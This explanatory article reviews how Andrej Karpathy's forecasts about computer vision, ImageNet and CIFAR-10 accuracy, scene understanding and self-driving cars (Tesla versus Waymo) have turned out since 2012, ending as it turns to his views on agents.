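# Andrej Karpathy's AI forecasts since 2012 and how they turned out

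## What did Karpathy predict in 2012?

Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher who has worked on computer vision, self-driving cars and language models. He did his doctorate at Stanford from 2011 to 2015 and co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He led AI at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, where his team built the vision system for Autopilot. He returned to OpenAI in 2023 and left a year later to start an education company, Eureka Labs, according to Roytburg's *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of 'vibe coding,' defects to Anthropic* (2026). In May 2026 he joined OpenAI's rival Anthropic to start a team that uses the company's model, Claude, to speed up research on training new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

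One of Karpathy's earliest public forecasts about the pace of AI progress appeared in a blog post on 22 October 2012, during his second year as a doctoral student. In *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, Karpathy (2012) used a single photograph to argue that the field was "really, really far away" from scene understanding, which goes beyond naming the objects in an image to working out what is happening, why, and what the people in it know and feel.

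### The photograph

The White House photographer Pete Souza took the picture on 9 August 2010 in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas in Austin (Eversberg, 2024, *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*). Marvin Nicholson, the president's trip director, is weighing himself, and Barack Obama has put a toe on the scale behind him. Other people in the room see this and are laughing.

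Karpathy challenged readers to spell out all the knowledge needed to understand the picture, and then tried it himself. He began with things that are more or less visible in the pixels. The viewer sees a group of people in a hallway, although it was actually a locker room. There are three mirrors, so some of the figures are reflections and not extra people. Obama's face takes up only a few pixels, but his suit and the suits around him help the viewer recognize him. The scale is harder to recognize because it is a small patch of white that blends into the background. The viewer identifies it from the man's pose and some knowledge of how people use objects. The foot is similarly difficult because in the flat image it is only one patch of colour next to another, yet the viewer sees it resting on top of the scale in a room with depth.

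The remaining inferences depend less and less on the image itself. A scale measures force, and Obama is leaning on this one, so the reading will be too high. The man being weighed does not know this because he is facing away and is unlikely to feel such a slight push. People are self-conscious about their weight, and in a few seconds he will be confused by a number much higher than he expects. The people in the background are already amused by the confusion they see coming, so the viewer has to reason about what some people think about what another person is about to think, which Karpathy called "frighteningly meta." Finally, the prank is a bit funnier because the prankster is the president, and presidents do not usually do this.

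All of this takes about half a second. Karpathy called the pixel values the tip of a huge iceberg and thought recovering the rest from prior knowledge was the hardest task ahead. He had no idea how to write a program that would do it.

### Four claims in one post

People tend to remember the post for its title, but it contains four separate claims, and they have not aged equally well.

In the title of his 2012 post, Karpathy claimed that computer vision and AI were still far from their goal. He called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with the task and the road ahead "long, uncertain and unclear". He gave no year or range of years. He closed by saying that all this depressed him and that maybe he should do a startup instead, since he had a really cool idea for an iPhone app.

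His next target was an argument he had come across in the field, that researchers needed only lots more data, "from images, video, maybe text", and a clever learning algorithm. To see what he was dismissing it helps to know how such an algorithm works. A neural network is a program that consists of layers of very simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after a small further adjustment. Given a photo of a dog, the first layer picks out edges between light and dark, later layers combine these into more complex features, and the last layer answers the question "dog or not?", to follow the account in *Helping robots see the big picture*. Nobody sets the weights by hand. In training, the program tries an example whose answer is known, measures its error, and works out for every weight whether a small increase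 would make the error larger or smaller. Then it moves each weight a little in the better direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

This is gradient descent, and training repeats it many times. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, uses only one or a few examples for each step. The supposed cures Karpathy listed all relate to this formula: a better measure of error, SGD, a step size that shrinks as training goes on, a method called Adagrad that gives each weight its own step size, and an "L1" penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. He thought too many pieces were still missing for understanding to "just pop out" of such things.

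Karpathy had seen the data-driven approach work, up to a point, when he expressed his doubt. His Stanford web page lists a 2011 Google internship on large-scale learning from unlabelled video and a 2012 paper with Adam Coates and Andrew Ng, in which an algorithm picked out concepts such as faces from a large set of YouTube frames without being told what a face was.

In the post's third claim, Karpathy expected that getting the right training data in the right form would be as central a problem as making the inferences. His example was where a computer would get the knowledge of how a scale works. This is consistent with his doubts about "more data", because his complaint was about the kind of data and not the amount. A million more photographs labeled "scale" would not contain the fact that leaning on a scale raises the reading.

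Finally, Karpathy discussed embodiment, which means having a body, or a robot's sensors and motors, through which a system learns by acting in the world. He called it a "seemingly inescapable conclusion" that "we may also need embodiment". In the same sentence, he wrote that "the only way" to build computers that interpret scenes as people do is to give them years of structured experience, the ability to interact with the world, and some "magical" learning architecture that he could barely imagine. The forecast is much stronger if readers go by "the only way" rather than "may".

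### What computers could do that month

Karpathy named two tests, ImageNet and Pascal VOC, as the state of the art. In ImageNet, a yearly contest, programs labeled whole photographs. In Pascal VOC, they also had to draw a box around each object, a task ImageNet had added by 2012. Pascal VOC had about 15,000 photographs in 20 categories, according to lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025). ImageNet had 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

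In the labelling task, a program made five guesses per photograph and got full credit if the right label was among them. In the slides for *Lecture 1*, Li and Karpathy (2015) give the example of a picture of a steel drum, for which the answer "scale, T-shirt, steel drum, drumstick, mud turtle" counts as correct. "Scale" is one of the thousand labels, so a program could have earned a perfect mark on the Obama photograph by returning that one word.

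Even on this modest task, progress had been slow. According to the same slides, the winning error was 28% in 2010, the contest's first year, and 26% in the second. In 2012, a team from Toronto (Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton) entered under the name SuperVision with a neural network now usually called AlexNet. Its error was 16.4% with the supplied training pictures and 15.3% with extra ones, according to ImageNet (2012). The runner-up, a group from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, about the same as the previous year's winner. The gap was wider on the box-drawing task, at 33.5% against 50.0%.

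How AlexNet won matters as much as the margin. Most of its rivals first converted each picture into hand-designed measurements of texture, shape and colour, then applied a fairly simple learning method to the results. AlexNet learned directly from raw pixels. It had 60 million weights and 650,000 units, and it trained for about a week on two graphics processors, using a new trick called dropout to keep it from memorising its examples. The basic idea was decades old. "We just did not have the computers that we needed," Yann LeCun, a pioneer of these networks, says of the 1980s in *Helping robots see the big picture*. Researchers also lacked the labelled pictures. AlexNet cut errors on the field's largest test by more than a third by combining a known kind of network with many more examples, a lot of computing and a few tricks, which looks very much like the approach Karpathy was about to dismiss.

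Karpathy had probably heard the results of the 2012 ImageNet contest when he wrote the post. ImageNet's timetable shows that participants had preliminary results on 8 October, that a workshop in Florence discussed them on 12 October, and that the full results went online on 13 October, nine days before the post. Fei-Fei Li, his doctoral adviser, was one of the organisers and opened the workshop. His lab had been running the contest since 2010, as Karpathy (2014) mentions in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*. Yet the post refers to ImageNet only as an example of how little the field was attempting.

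AlexNet's result did not contradict him. Li's workshop slides, which ImageNet hosts, describe the "holy grail" of the field as "recognizing everything in the visual world", and Karpathy argued that a machine could do all of that and still miss the joke. Work on body pose and on recognising actions came closer to what he wanted, but he found it "specific, disconnected" and only half working. AlexNet was evidence of how quickly labelling could improve, but nobody could tell from a labelling contest whether the same method would extend to understanding physics and what people are thinking.

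### An earlier forecast, with numbers

Karpathy had already made a forecast about CIFAR-10 that is much easier to check. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as bird, cat and dog, with 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. In 2011 the best program, by Coates and colleagues, got about 80% of the test pictures right. To see how well a person would do, Karpathy wrote a small program that showed him one picture at a time and let him choose a category by pressing a key from 0 to 9. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), he reported getting about 94% right on 400 pictures. With a sample that small, the figure could easily be off by two points either way. He thought some of the images he missed were unfair.

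After the exercise, his impression was that "it will be hard to go above 80%", though improvements "up to range of about 85-90%" might be possible. His main reason was that the training set was too small. The test pictures showed all kinds of birds, at all sizes and angles and sometimes only in part, and the nearest training picture was often no help in classifying them. He added that the ceiling depended on how wrong he was about the shortage of training pictures.

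In 2015 Karpathy added a note to the post saying that programs now reached 95% accuracy, one point above his own score, and that his prediction was "way off". CIFAR-10 still had the same 50,000 training pictures, so the shortage of examples had been much less of a barrier than he supposed.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, worried that years of picking the best programs by their scores on the same test pictures had inflated those scores. They collected a new test set, as close to the original as they could make it, and accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points across a broad range of models. Subtracting that from 95% gives 85 to 91%, roughly the top of Karpathy's range. The forecast was still wrong, because it was about scores on the standard test, and human accuracy on the new pictures might be lower as well. But the 95% benchmark score overstated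 how well the programs could do on pictures that nobody had tuned them on, and the same caution applies to other benchmark scores.

### How to judge a forecast like this

Most of the systems relevant to Karpathy's forecasts did not exist in 2012. A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to make it useful. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text; recent ones can explain the Obama photograph. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. In March 2026, for example, Karpathy left a coding agent alone for two days to improve the training code of a small language model. Roytburg reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. In his forecasts about agents, Karpathy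 often means something stricter, a system that one would hire like an employee or an intern.

The obvious test of a forecast is its timing. A forecast was too pessimistic if the predicted thing came sooner than forecast, and too optimistic if it came later, whether the outcome was good or bad. The reasons need a separate check, since a forecaster can name the right obstacle but misjudge how long it will last, or get the date right by luck. Some forecasts are worded too loosely for either test, but the CIFAR-10 forecast is specific enough. Although it has no date, it gives a ceiling, so a single program scoring above 90% would prove it wrong.

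The 2012 post is harder to judge because "really, really far away" could fit almost any outcome. Excluding it for that reason, as a strict scorer would, seems too lenient to Karpathy. He also described the road as long and unclear and asked how the field could "ever" get from here to there, so a reader in 2012 would have thought of decades, not a few years. On that reading, the claim can be judged, but only roughly.

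Karpathy's doubts about data and recipes are hard to judge because it is unclear what counts as a trick. If a new neural network design succeeds, that refutes him if the design is just one more trick, but proves him right if it is one of his missing pieces of the puzzle. It is fairest to hold him to the items he listed, which were more data and adjustments to the training procedure. His remark about getting the right data also has no threshold, but one can at least look at where later researchers had to put their effort. The claim that embodiment *may* be necessary can hardly turn out false, but the claim that it is the *only way* is false if even one system without a body can interpret a scene as people do.

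## How soon could machines understand such a picture?

Two years after the post, Karpathy tested himself on ImageNet's labelling task to measure the gap between people and machines. A Google team had just won the 2014 contest with GoogLeNet, a neural network whose five guesses per picture missed the right label on 6.7% of the test pictures, less than half of AlexNet's error in 2012. Nobody knew how well a person would do. People had supplied the labels, but only by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture showed a Border terrier, which is much easier than choosing among a thousand categories.

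### One person against GoogLeNet

Karpathy built a web page that showed each picture beside the full list of categories, with 13 example photographs for every category and related categories next to each other. He first thought of hiring online workers, then students, but even his lab mates found the task too hard. When he used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 categories, people still made errors on 13 to 15% of the pictures. In the end he did the job himself. He practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute, and enjoyed the first 200 or so.

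Karpathy's error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures, or roughly 76 mistakes against 102. He calculated that if the two were equally good, a gap that large in his favour would turn up about 2% of the time. A second labeller, with less training, labelled 280 pictures with an error of about 12%. The "human accuracy" that people later quoted from this experiment is therefore the score of one person, Karpathy, who had become very good at identifying dog breeds.

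Karpathy and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistakes. Fine distinctions between breeds and species accounted for 37% of Karpathy's errors and only 7% of GoogLeNet's. In another 24% of his errors, he had not realised that the right category was on the list. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors, but none of Karpathy's, involved small or thin objects. Karpathy attributed this difference to people's use of context. For example, a person who sees a few feathers near a hand can work out that the hand is holding a quill. Recognising the scale in the Obama photograph requires the same kind of inference. This suggests that the 2014 network was still weak at a skill the photograph required, even though its overall score was close to Karpathy's.

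He then predicted that people would "soon" be able to beat the best programs at labelling only with "significant effort, expertise, and time." He expected some of the machine's weaknesses, such as its trouble with photo filters and rotated pictures, to disappear fairly easily, but thought drawings, toys and statues might be harder.

Programs beat Karpathy's 5.1% error rate within six months. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error of 4.94% in February 2015, and Karpathy added a note that month saying that several results had beaten his and that he was "astonished" by the speed. The margin was too small to mean much, because he was tested on only 1,500 pictures. That gives his score a sampling error of about 1.1 points either way, so his true rate could have been anywhere from 4.0 to 6.2%. According to *review of state of the arts 1*, the best result for 2015 was 3.57%, which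 is clearly below that range. Karpathy guessed that dedicated experts working together might reach 3%, with 2% as an optimistic limit.

The forecast was therefore right about the direction but a little too pessimistic about the pace, since significant effort by one trained person almost immediately stopped being enough to beat the networks. It was also much better than his CIFAR-10 forecast. He had spent a week studying the network's errors, so he had less need to guess the limit of its accuracy.

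### From labels to sentences

Karpathy ended his account of the experiment by asking how machines and people would compare on more complex kinds of image understanding. His doctoral work was already moving toward such tasks. In *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (2015), he and Fei-Fei Li presented a system they had built to write a sentence about a picture.

Systems like this join two networks. One turns the picture into a list of numbers, much as a labelling network does. The other takes those numbers and produces a sentence one word at a time, with each choice depending on the picture and on the words so far:

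P(sentence | picture) = P(word 1 | picture) × P(word 2 | picture, word 1) × …

The system is trained on photographs with captions that people have written, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make those captions more probable. Karpathy and Li also trained it to match phrases to parts of a picture, although the captions do not include those matches. Karpathy later built a system with Justin Johnson, listed on his home page as "dense captioning", that described many regions of a picture separately.

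This was a step beyond naming objects, because a sentence can express a relation, such as a man being *on* a scale. But it fell far short of what the 2012 list required. "Several men in suits are standing in a hallway" would be a good caption for the Obama photograph by the standards of such a system, but it leaves out everything that makes the picture funny. The training didn't require the program to infer what the man on the scale knew or was about to see. A caption can also leave out the parts of a scene that the program failed to interpret.

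Visual question answering is a better check. A program gets a picture and a written question about it, and the person who writes the question decides what matters. LDV Capital, an investment firm that hosted a 2017 talk by the Facebook researcher Larry Zitnick, called this an exciting area of work on images and language. Zitnick led COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs that many captioning systems trained on.

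### How Karpathy's view moved

Karpathy kept working on the approach he had doubted. In *Feature Learning Escapades* (2014), he traced his paper on classifying videos with neural networks to his 2011 Google internship, more than a year before the pessimistic post. When he returned to Google in 2013, he trained networks on labelled YouTube videos instead of unlabelled ones, a method called supervised learning because every example comes with its answer.

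Supervised learning was improving quickly at the time. Between 2014 and 2015, the best accuracy on a large collection of sports videos rose from 63.9% to 73.1%, and the best score on Pascal VOC's box-drawing task rose from 63.8% to 76.4%, according to *review of state of the arts 1*.

In November 2015 Karpathy published *Short Story on AI: A Cognitive Discontinuity*, set in a future where AGI has grown out of scaled-up supervised learning. He prefers to define AGI as a system that does any economically valuable task at human level or better. Three years earlier, he had thought too many pieces were missing for supervised learning to lead there. He now found it plausible enough to build a fictional future on, though a writer can explore an idea in fiction without believing or forecasting it. The line under his name on his home page later read "I like to train deep neural nets on large datasets",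 which is close to the approach he had earlier argued would not be enough.

### Back to the photograph

In March 2023, ten years and five months after the post, OpenAI announced GPT-4 as a model that could take images as well as text. ChatGPT users got image input that autumn. Recent vision-language models can explain the prank, and how they work helps show which parts of Karpathy's list turned out to be hard.

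In the common design, one network cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A large language model then processes these lists together with the words of the question and predicts an answer piece by piece. The captioning systems of 2015 had a similar design. The main change is in the language model, which is now first trained on an enormous amount of text covering a wide range of subjects.

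That text contains much of the knowledge Karpathy wondered how to give a computer. People have written down how scales work, that many people are sensitive about their weight, that pranks depend on the victim not knowing, and that presidents are expected to be dignified. A model with this background needs only the particular facts from the picture: a man is on a scale, he is facing away, and someone's foot is on the scale's edge.

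Karpathy's list ran from what is visible in the pixels to what people think about other people's thoughts, and in 2012 the later items looked harder. For a model trained mainly on text, the order of difficulty may be closer to the reverse. It can learn common social knowledge by reading, but not whether the shoe in this picture is resting on the scale or on the floor behind it, or which of the figures are reflections.

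The famous photograph is a poor test because explanations of it appear next to the picture on the internet. The caption in Eversberg's 2024 article, for example, identifies both men and says that Obama is jokingly putting his toe on the scale, and the text below repeats Karpathy's challenge to explain the scene. Other websites have copies of Karpathy's post, with the whole list of inferences. A developer who trains a model on a large sample of the web will probably include some of these pages. The model may then recognise the photograph and repeat an explanation from its training data, without working out the mirrors, the foot or the man's line of sight.

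A model that explains the photograph correctly may be interpreting the picture or repeating its training data, and the answer alone does not show which. Even if the photograph was not in the training data, a correct answer would show only that the model could handle one scene, with one joke, in which one of the people is among the most recognisable in the world.

Changing the scene would be more informative. A photographer could restage it with strangers and put the foot on the floor, an inch from the scale. The reading would then be correct, and a model that still described the prank would be relying on the familiar story. In a second version, the foot is on the scale but the man being weighed has turned round and can see it, so he knows about the prank and the number won't confuse him. In a third, the people laughing are looking at a phone, so the foot no longer explains their amusement.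 Each version changes one inference and leaves most of the picture as it was, so the tester can see which inference fails. A group of people would need to answer the same questions, because human accuracy is rarely 100% and depends a lot on who is answering and how hard they try, as Karpathy discovered on ImageNet.

Karpathy himself did not think the problem of vision was solved. When Patel interviewed him in October 2025, he said one of the faults of AI agents was that they were not "multimodal enough", meaning not good enough at handling images and other material besides text. He was judging them on whether they could do useful work reliably, which is a higher standard than explaining a photograph.

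### How the four claims came out

"Really, really far away" was too pessimistic for the photograph he chose. The best defence of the forecast is that eleven years is a long time, nearly three times the length of his doctorate, and that most of the methods that made the difference did not exist in 2012.

This defence is weak because Karpathy saw no path at all, not even a long one. A fairly continuous line of work leads from AlexNet, which had just won the ImageNet contest when he wrote, through captioning to vision-language models. He was moderately wrong about the timing and much more wrong about the route. How far this verdict applies beyond this one picture depends on how well models handle unfamiliar scenes, which can't be judged from one photograph.

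His doubt about more data and a clever learning algorithm held up worst. Developers still train these models by gradient descent on a measure of prediction error, with a step size that shrinks over time. A standard method is Adam, a descendant of Adagrad, which he had listed among the supposed cures. The data are images, video and text, as in the argument he was dismissing, though text, which he had listed last and with a "maybe", proved very important.

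In partial defence of his 2012 post, Karpathy could fairly say that two of the missing pieces were the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models, and training on human judgements of which answers are good. But both are general-purpose methods that contain nothing about scales, mirrors or other people's minds. To a large extent, an understanding of such things did "just pop out" once developers applied these methods to enough data.

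Karpathy was closer to right in claiming that getting the right data would be as central as making the inferences. Each advance came with a new kind of data: labelled photographs for AlexNet, photographs with sentences for the captioning systems, and then text on a vast scale. He later ran a team at Tesla that labelled its own data, a job he lists first among the team's tasks. He did not foresee that the right form of data would be as ordinary as text people had already written for each other, including explanations of how a scale works.

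Embodiment is the easiest of the four to judge if one takes "the only way" literally. GPT-4 had no body and no years of acting in the world, so if its account of the photograph counts as interpreting a scene, embodiment is not the only way. One could reply that people learned about scales and embarrassment by having bodies, and that a model trained on their writing benefits from that experience second-hand. This seems true, but Karpathy wrote that the computer itself would need the experience and the ability to interact. It is harder to dismiss the reply that models do not interpret scenes "like we do", only well enough to describe them. Restaged scenes like the ones above would be one way to test this.

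Karpathy's background may have made the idea attractive to him. His master's research was on teaching simulated bodies to move, and he published a paper on motor skills in the same year as the post. By the time of *The space of minds* (2025), he was treating an embodied self as a feature of animal intelligence. He described animal intelligence as a single point in a large space of possible minds, produced by a very different process from the one that produces AI. On that view, having a body explains how people came to understand scenes, but machines do not necessarily need one.

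In February 2026 a group at Brown University responded to a post claiming that computer vision as we know it would disappear into systems that learn to act. They accepted that this might happen for narrow robot tasks such as navigation or simple picking and placing. But they pointed out that people also use computer vision without robots, for example to study animal behavior, and argued that the field should aim for an understanding of the physical world that does not depend on any particular action.

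## Was he too optimistic about self-driving cars?

Karpathy's first forecast about self-driving cars was, by his own account, much too optimistic. In October 2025 he told Patel that around 2014 a friend who worked on Google's self-driving cars, now Waymo, had taken him for a ride around Palo Alto. He said the drive was perfect and he thought self-driving "was very close". In a talk a few months earlier, quoted by Electrek (2025), he dated the ride to 2013 and said it lasted about 30 minutes, on highways and ordinary streets, and nobody had to intervene. He remembered thinking that self-driving was "imminent".

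This forecast is known only from his own recollection, and people who tell a story as a lesson may exaggerate how naive they were. Still, the error is large on any reading. Waymo first opened a driverless service to the general public in October 2020, six or seven years after the ride, and only in part of the Phoenix area.

### Why one perfect ride proved so little

Karpathy now attributes his mistake to a "demo-to-product gap", which he thinks is widest where failures have serious consequences. Self-driving demos go back at least to 1986, when a truck at Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads.

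If one car completes 90% of its rides without a mistake and another completes 99.999%, a passenger who takes a single ride in each will probably notice no difference. But Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). At that volume, cars like the first would make mistakes on about 50,000 rides a week, and cars like the second on about five.

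Karpathy's rule for the work in between is the march of nines. Going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and so on. After n nines,

failure rate = 1 / 10ⁿ

so each equal portion of work cuts failures to a tenth of what they were. Karpathy told Patel that in about five years at Tesla his team went through "maybe three nines or two nines", which is one nine every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that pace three more would take five to seven and a half years. Counting from July 2022, when he left, Tesla would get there between mid-2027 and early 2030.

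These dates are very rough. Karpathy was guessing at the number of nines, and he did not say whether he was counting failures per mile, per ride or per difficult situation. He also did not say how many nines a driverless service needs. The rule is about work rather than time, so a bigger team or more computing power could speed up progress.

Later nines may also take more work because failures become harder to collect. If a car's failure rate falls from one in 100 rides to one in 100,000, engineers need a thousand times as many rides to get the same number of failures to study. Equal work per nine is plausible only if driving data grows about as fast as failures become rarer. A large fleet of customers' cars is one way to get that data, and Karpathy thought such a fleet mattered more than extra sensors.

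Waymo's safety record allows a partial check. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than for comparable human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes. This implies about 185 crashes for Waymo, or one every 1.5 million miles, and about 1,030 for human drivers over the same distance, or one every 260,000 miles. A nine is a tenfold reduction, so on a logarithmic scale Waymo's roughly 5.6-fold reduction is about three quarters of a nine. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found a difference of half a nine, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million Waymo miles, against 4.06 per million for human drivers.

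The march of nines is a claim about pace, though, and these figures are cumulative. In December 2023 Waymo reported 85% fewer injury crashes over its first 7.1 million driverless miles. The human benchmarks differ, but Waymo's advantage has clearly not grown by close to a nine since then. That may not reflect how much the software has improved, because other drivers cause many of the crashes and Waymo has moved into new cities and onto freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also cautioned in Sataua's article that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the older miles may come from a different product. The published figures therefore can't settle whether the rule holds.

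Waymo says its mistakes in November 2026 caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in those statistics. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and barred them on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had already done so in May after similar incidents, made corrections, and brought the rides back gradually from late July. These events fit Karpathy's description of products that, once in real use, turn out to have "pockets of behavior that need patching".

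### What he forecast at Tesla

Elon Musk made some of the promises for which Karpathy is easily blamed. In April 2019, at an investor event called Autonomy Day, Musk said he was very confident that Tesla would have driverless taxis the following year, and talked of more than a million cars capable of the work. Tesla started carrying passengers in June 2025, with 10 to 12 cars and staff to supervise them. As late as 20 August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously.

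Karpathy also spoke at Autonomy Day, but about sensors rather than dates. He argued that people drive by sight and that roads are designed for it. He saw lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, as a shortcut that produces quick demos but puts off the real problem of visual recognition. The dates were Musk's, though Karpathy's talk probably made them sound more credible.

Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in 2021, and Karpathy explained why at a computer vision conference that June. Radar and camera readings sometimes conflicted. For example, the radar could register a bridge over the road as a stationary obstacle, and the software then had to choose which sensor to use. He argued that once the cameras were good enough at estimating distance and speed, the radar mostly added noise.

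In an October 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, after leaving Tesla, Karpathy extended the argument to the whole industry. *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors* (Templeton, 2022) summarises his reasoning. He argued that cameras are necessary for driving and should also be sufficient. Every other sensor costs more than its purchase price, he said, because someone has to calibrate it, secure the supply and maintain software for it. He also considered detailed maps too expensive to keep up to date. He predicted that other companies would eventually drop lidar and radar.

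Templeton also reports that Jesse Levinson, who ran the robotaxi company Zoox, agreed that extra sensors mean more work and more noise but considered the problem manageable. A taxi earns fares all day, which can cover equipment that would be too expensive in a family car. Most teams accepted that cameras might be enough one day. They disagreed about when, and lidar could already detect many obstacles reliably. Templeton added that the price of electronics tends to plummet, which weakens objections based on cost. After Tesla removed radar, Autopilot had a lower top speed for over a year, and many owners complained that their cars braked for obstacles that were not there.

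Karpathy's view that cameras could be enough looks more right now than it did in 2022. Tesla carries paying passengers without lidar, radar or anyone in the driver's seat, which no company could do with cameras alone when he made the argument. He was less right that rivals would drop lidar. The Chinese carmaker XPeng dropped it from new models in 2024, but Waymo's latest system still has four lidar units, down from five. Using lidar, Waymo also offered driverless rides to the public more than five years before Tesla did.

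### Tesla against Waymo

Karpathy's most interesting driving forecast is about whether Tesla or Waymo will win. In No Priors' *The Road to Autonomous Intelligence with Andrej Karpathy* (2024), he said that Tesla was ahead, although it did not look that way. He thought that Tesla had a software problem and Waymo had a hardware problem, and that software problems were much easier to solve. Tesla already had cars on the road all over the world, while Waymo still had to build and equip a fleet. Earlier that year, in the essay *Self-driving as a case study for AGI*, he had described the automation of driving as a gradual process in which cars first take over part of the job and fully driverless service then spreads from place to place.

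He repeated the forecast to Patel in 2025. He said Waymo had an early start because it could pack so many sensors into a car, but that Tesla's strategy was "more scalable" and self-driving would end up looking "a lot more like that". He thought Waymo had so few cars because they were not economical. He also found the empty driver's seat a little deceptive, since people in remote centres help the cars, and in his view Waymo had moved the person out of the passenger's sight rather than really removed them. He admitted that he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system, and he was comparing it with Tesla's program, which he had helped to build.

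In late 2026, Waymo is well ahead of Tesla in use, with half a million rides a week. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it operates in 13 areas and offered freeway rides in five of them before the pause. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* gives Tesla's list of service areas on 19 November: eight cities in Texas and Florida, plus the San Francisco Bay Area, where drivers still supervise the cars.

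Tesla's robotaxi mileage is growing quickly from a small base. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the cars had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by late July and a million by 3 September. On 2 December the company announced ten million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, points out that this total may include supervised driving. If it does not, the fleet drove about six times as many miles per day in the autumn as in August. Kothari also notes that Waymo took ten years to drive its first ten million miles. But Waymo was inventing much of the technology, and a company that starts later should be faster.

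The size of Tesla's fleet is also uncertain. A crowd-sourced tracker puts it at more than 1,300 vehicles. Cybercabs are two-seat taxis that Tesla builds without a steering wheel or pedals. Hale (2026) found in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that riders had logged only 518 of the registered Cybercabs. A registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. Waymo had about 2,500 cars a year earlier.

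The way Tesla is expanding matters more for Karpathy's forecast. If its advantage were software that works anywhere and cars that customers already own, driverless service should spread quickly over large areas once the software is good enough. So far Tesla has opened one city at a time and kept its taxis inside mapped boundaries, much as Waymo does. Fort Worth, which opened on 2 November, was its first new city in about three months, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*, 2026). Tesla is also building a special vehicle for its taxi service, which suggests that it has a hardware problem of its own. The version of Full Self-Driving that it sells to car owners still has "Supervised" in its name. But regulation explains some of this, because Texas and Florida have fewer restrictions than most states. Tesla's fleet has also grown fast, from a dozen cars to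 over a thousand in a year and a half.

Safety could decide the contest, and the evidence on it is lopsided. Over ten million miles, Waymo's rate would produce about seven injury crashes, and the human rate about 38. The comparison is rough because the roads and cities differ, but Tesla has now driven ten million miles, enough for a complete crash record to be informative. It released no further details when it announced that figure.

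Karpathy was right that remote staff are part of Waymo's service. Reimer makes the same point and prefers to call the cars "highly automated" instead of autonomous. But Tesla uses remote staff too. Remote help is a serious weakness only if each worker can support just a few cars. Waymo's growth shows that people want the rides, but not that the fares cover the costs.

Karpathy's 2024 claim that Tesla was *already* ahead was wrong by any measure of driverless service. His forecast that Tesla will win at scale is still open, because he gave no date for it and neither company is close to the scale he had in mind.

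### When is self-driving finished?

When Patel asked why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy objected that it was still not done. He was referring to self-driving "at scale", so common that people "don't have to get a driver's license".

By that standard, self-driving cars are still at the beginning. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Waymo's entire safety record covers roughly as many miles as Americans drive in 45 minutes.

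How wrong he was in 2013 or 2014 depends on what counts as the arrival of self-driving cars. He was too optimistic by several years if it means a driverless ride that the public could order somewhere, and by more than a decade if it means a service in a dozen or more cities. If it means a country where nobody needs a licence, the error is still growing, and his later view that the work is "not even near done" is correct. That view was also fairly safe, since such a demanding standard leaves little risk of being wrong for many years.

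More nines may not be enough for robotaxis to expand. Reimer thinks they will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to do so. If that means a hundred times safer, Waymo would have to cut its injury crashes by another factor of 18, or about one and a quarter nines. At the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, that would take only two or three years. But if other drivers cause most of the remaining crashes, better software cannot eliminate those crashes while people are still driving. Karpathy also expects law, insurance and public acceptance to take time, and mentioned people putting traffic cones on Waymo's cars.

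## Was "the decade of agents" too slow?

Karpathy got many of his intuitions about agents from self-driving, but he had also misjudged agents themselves. At OpenAI, in about 2016, he worked on a program meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It used reinforcement learning, which means it tried things and got a reward when they worked. A program that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so this one had very little to learn from. He told Patel that the project was "way too early" and that researchers needed language models first.

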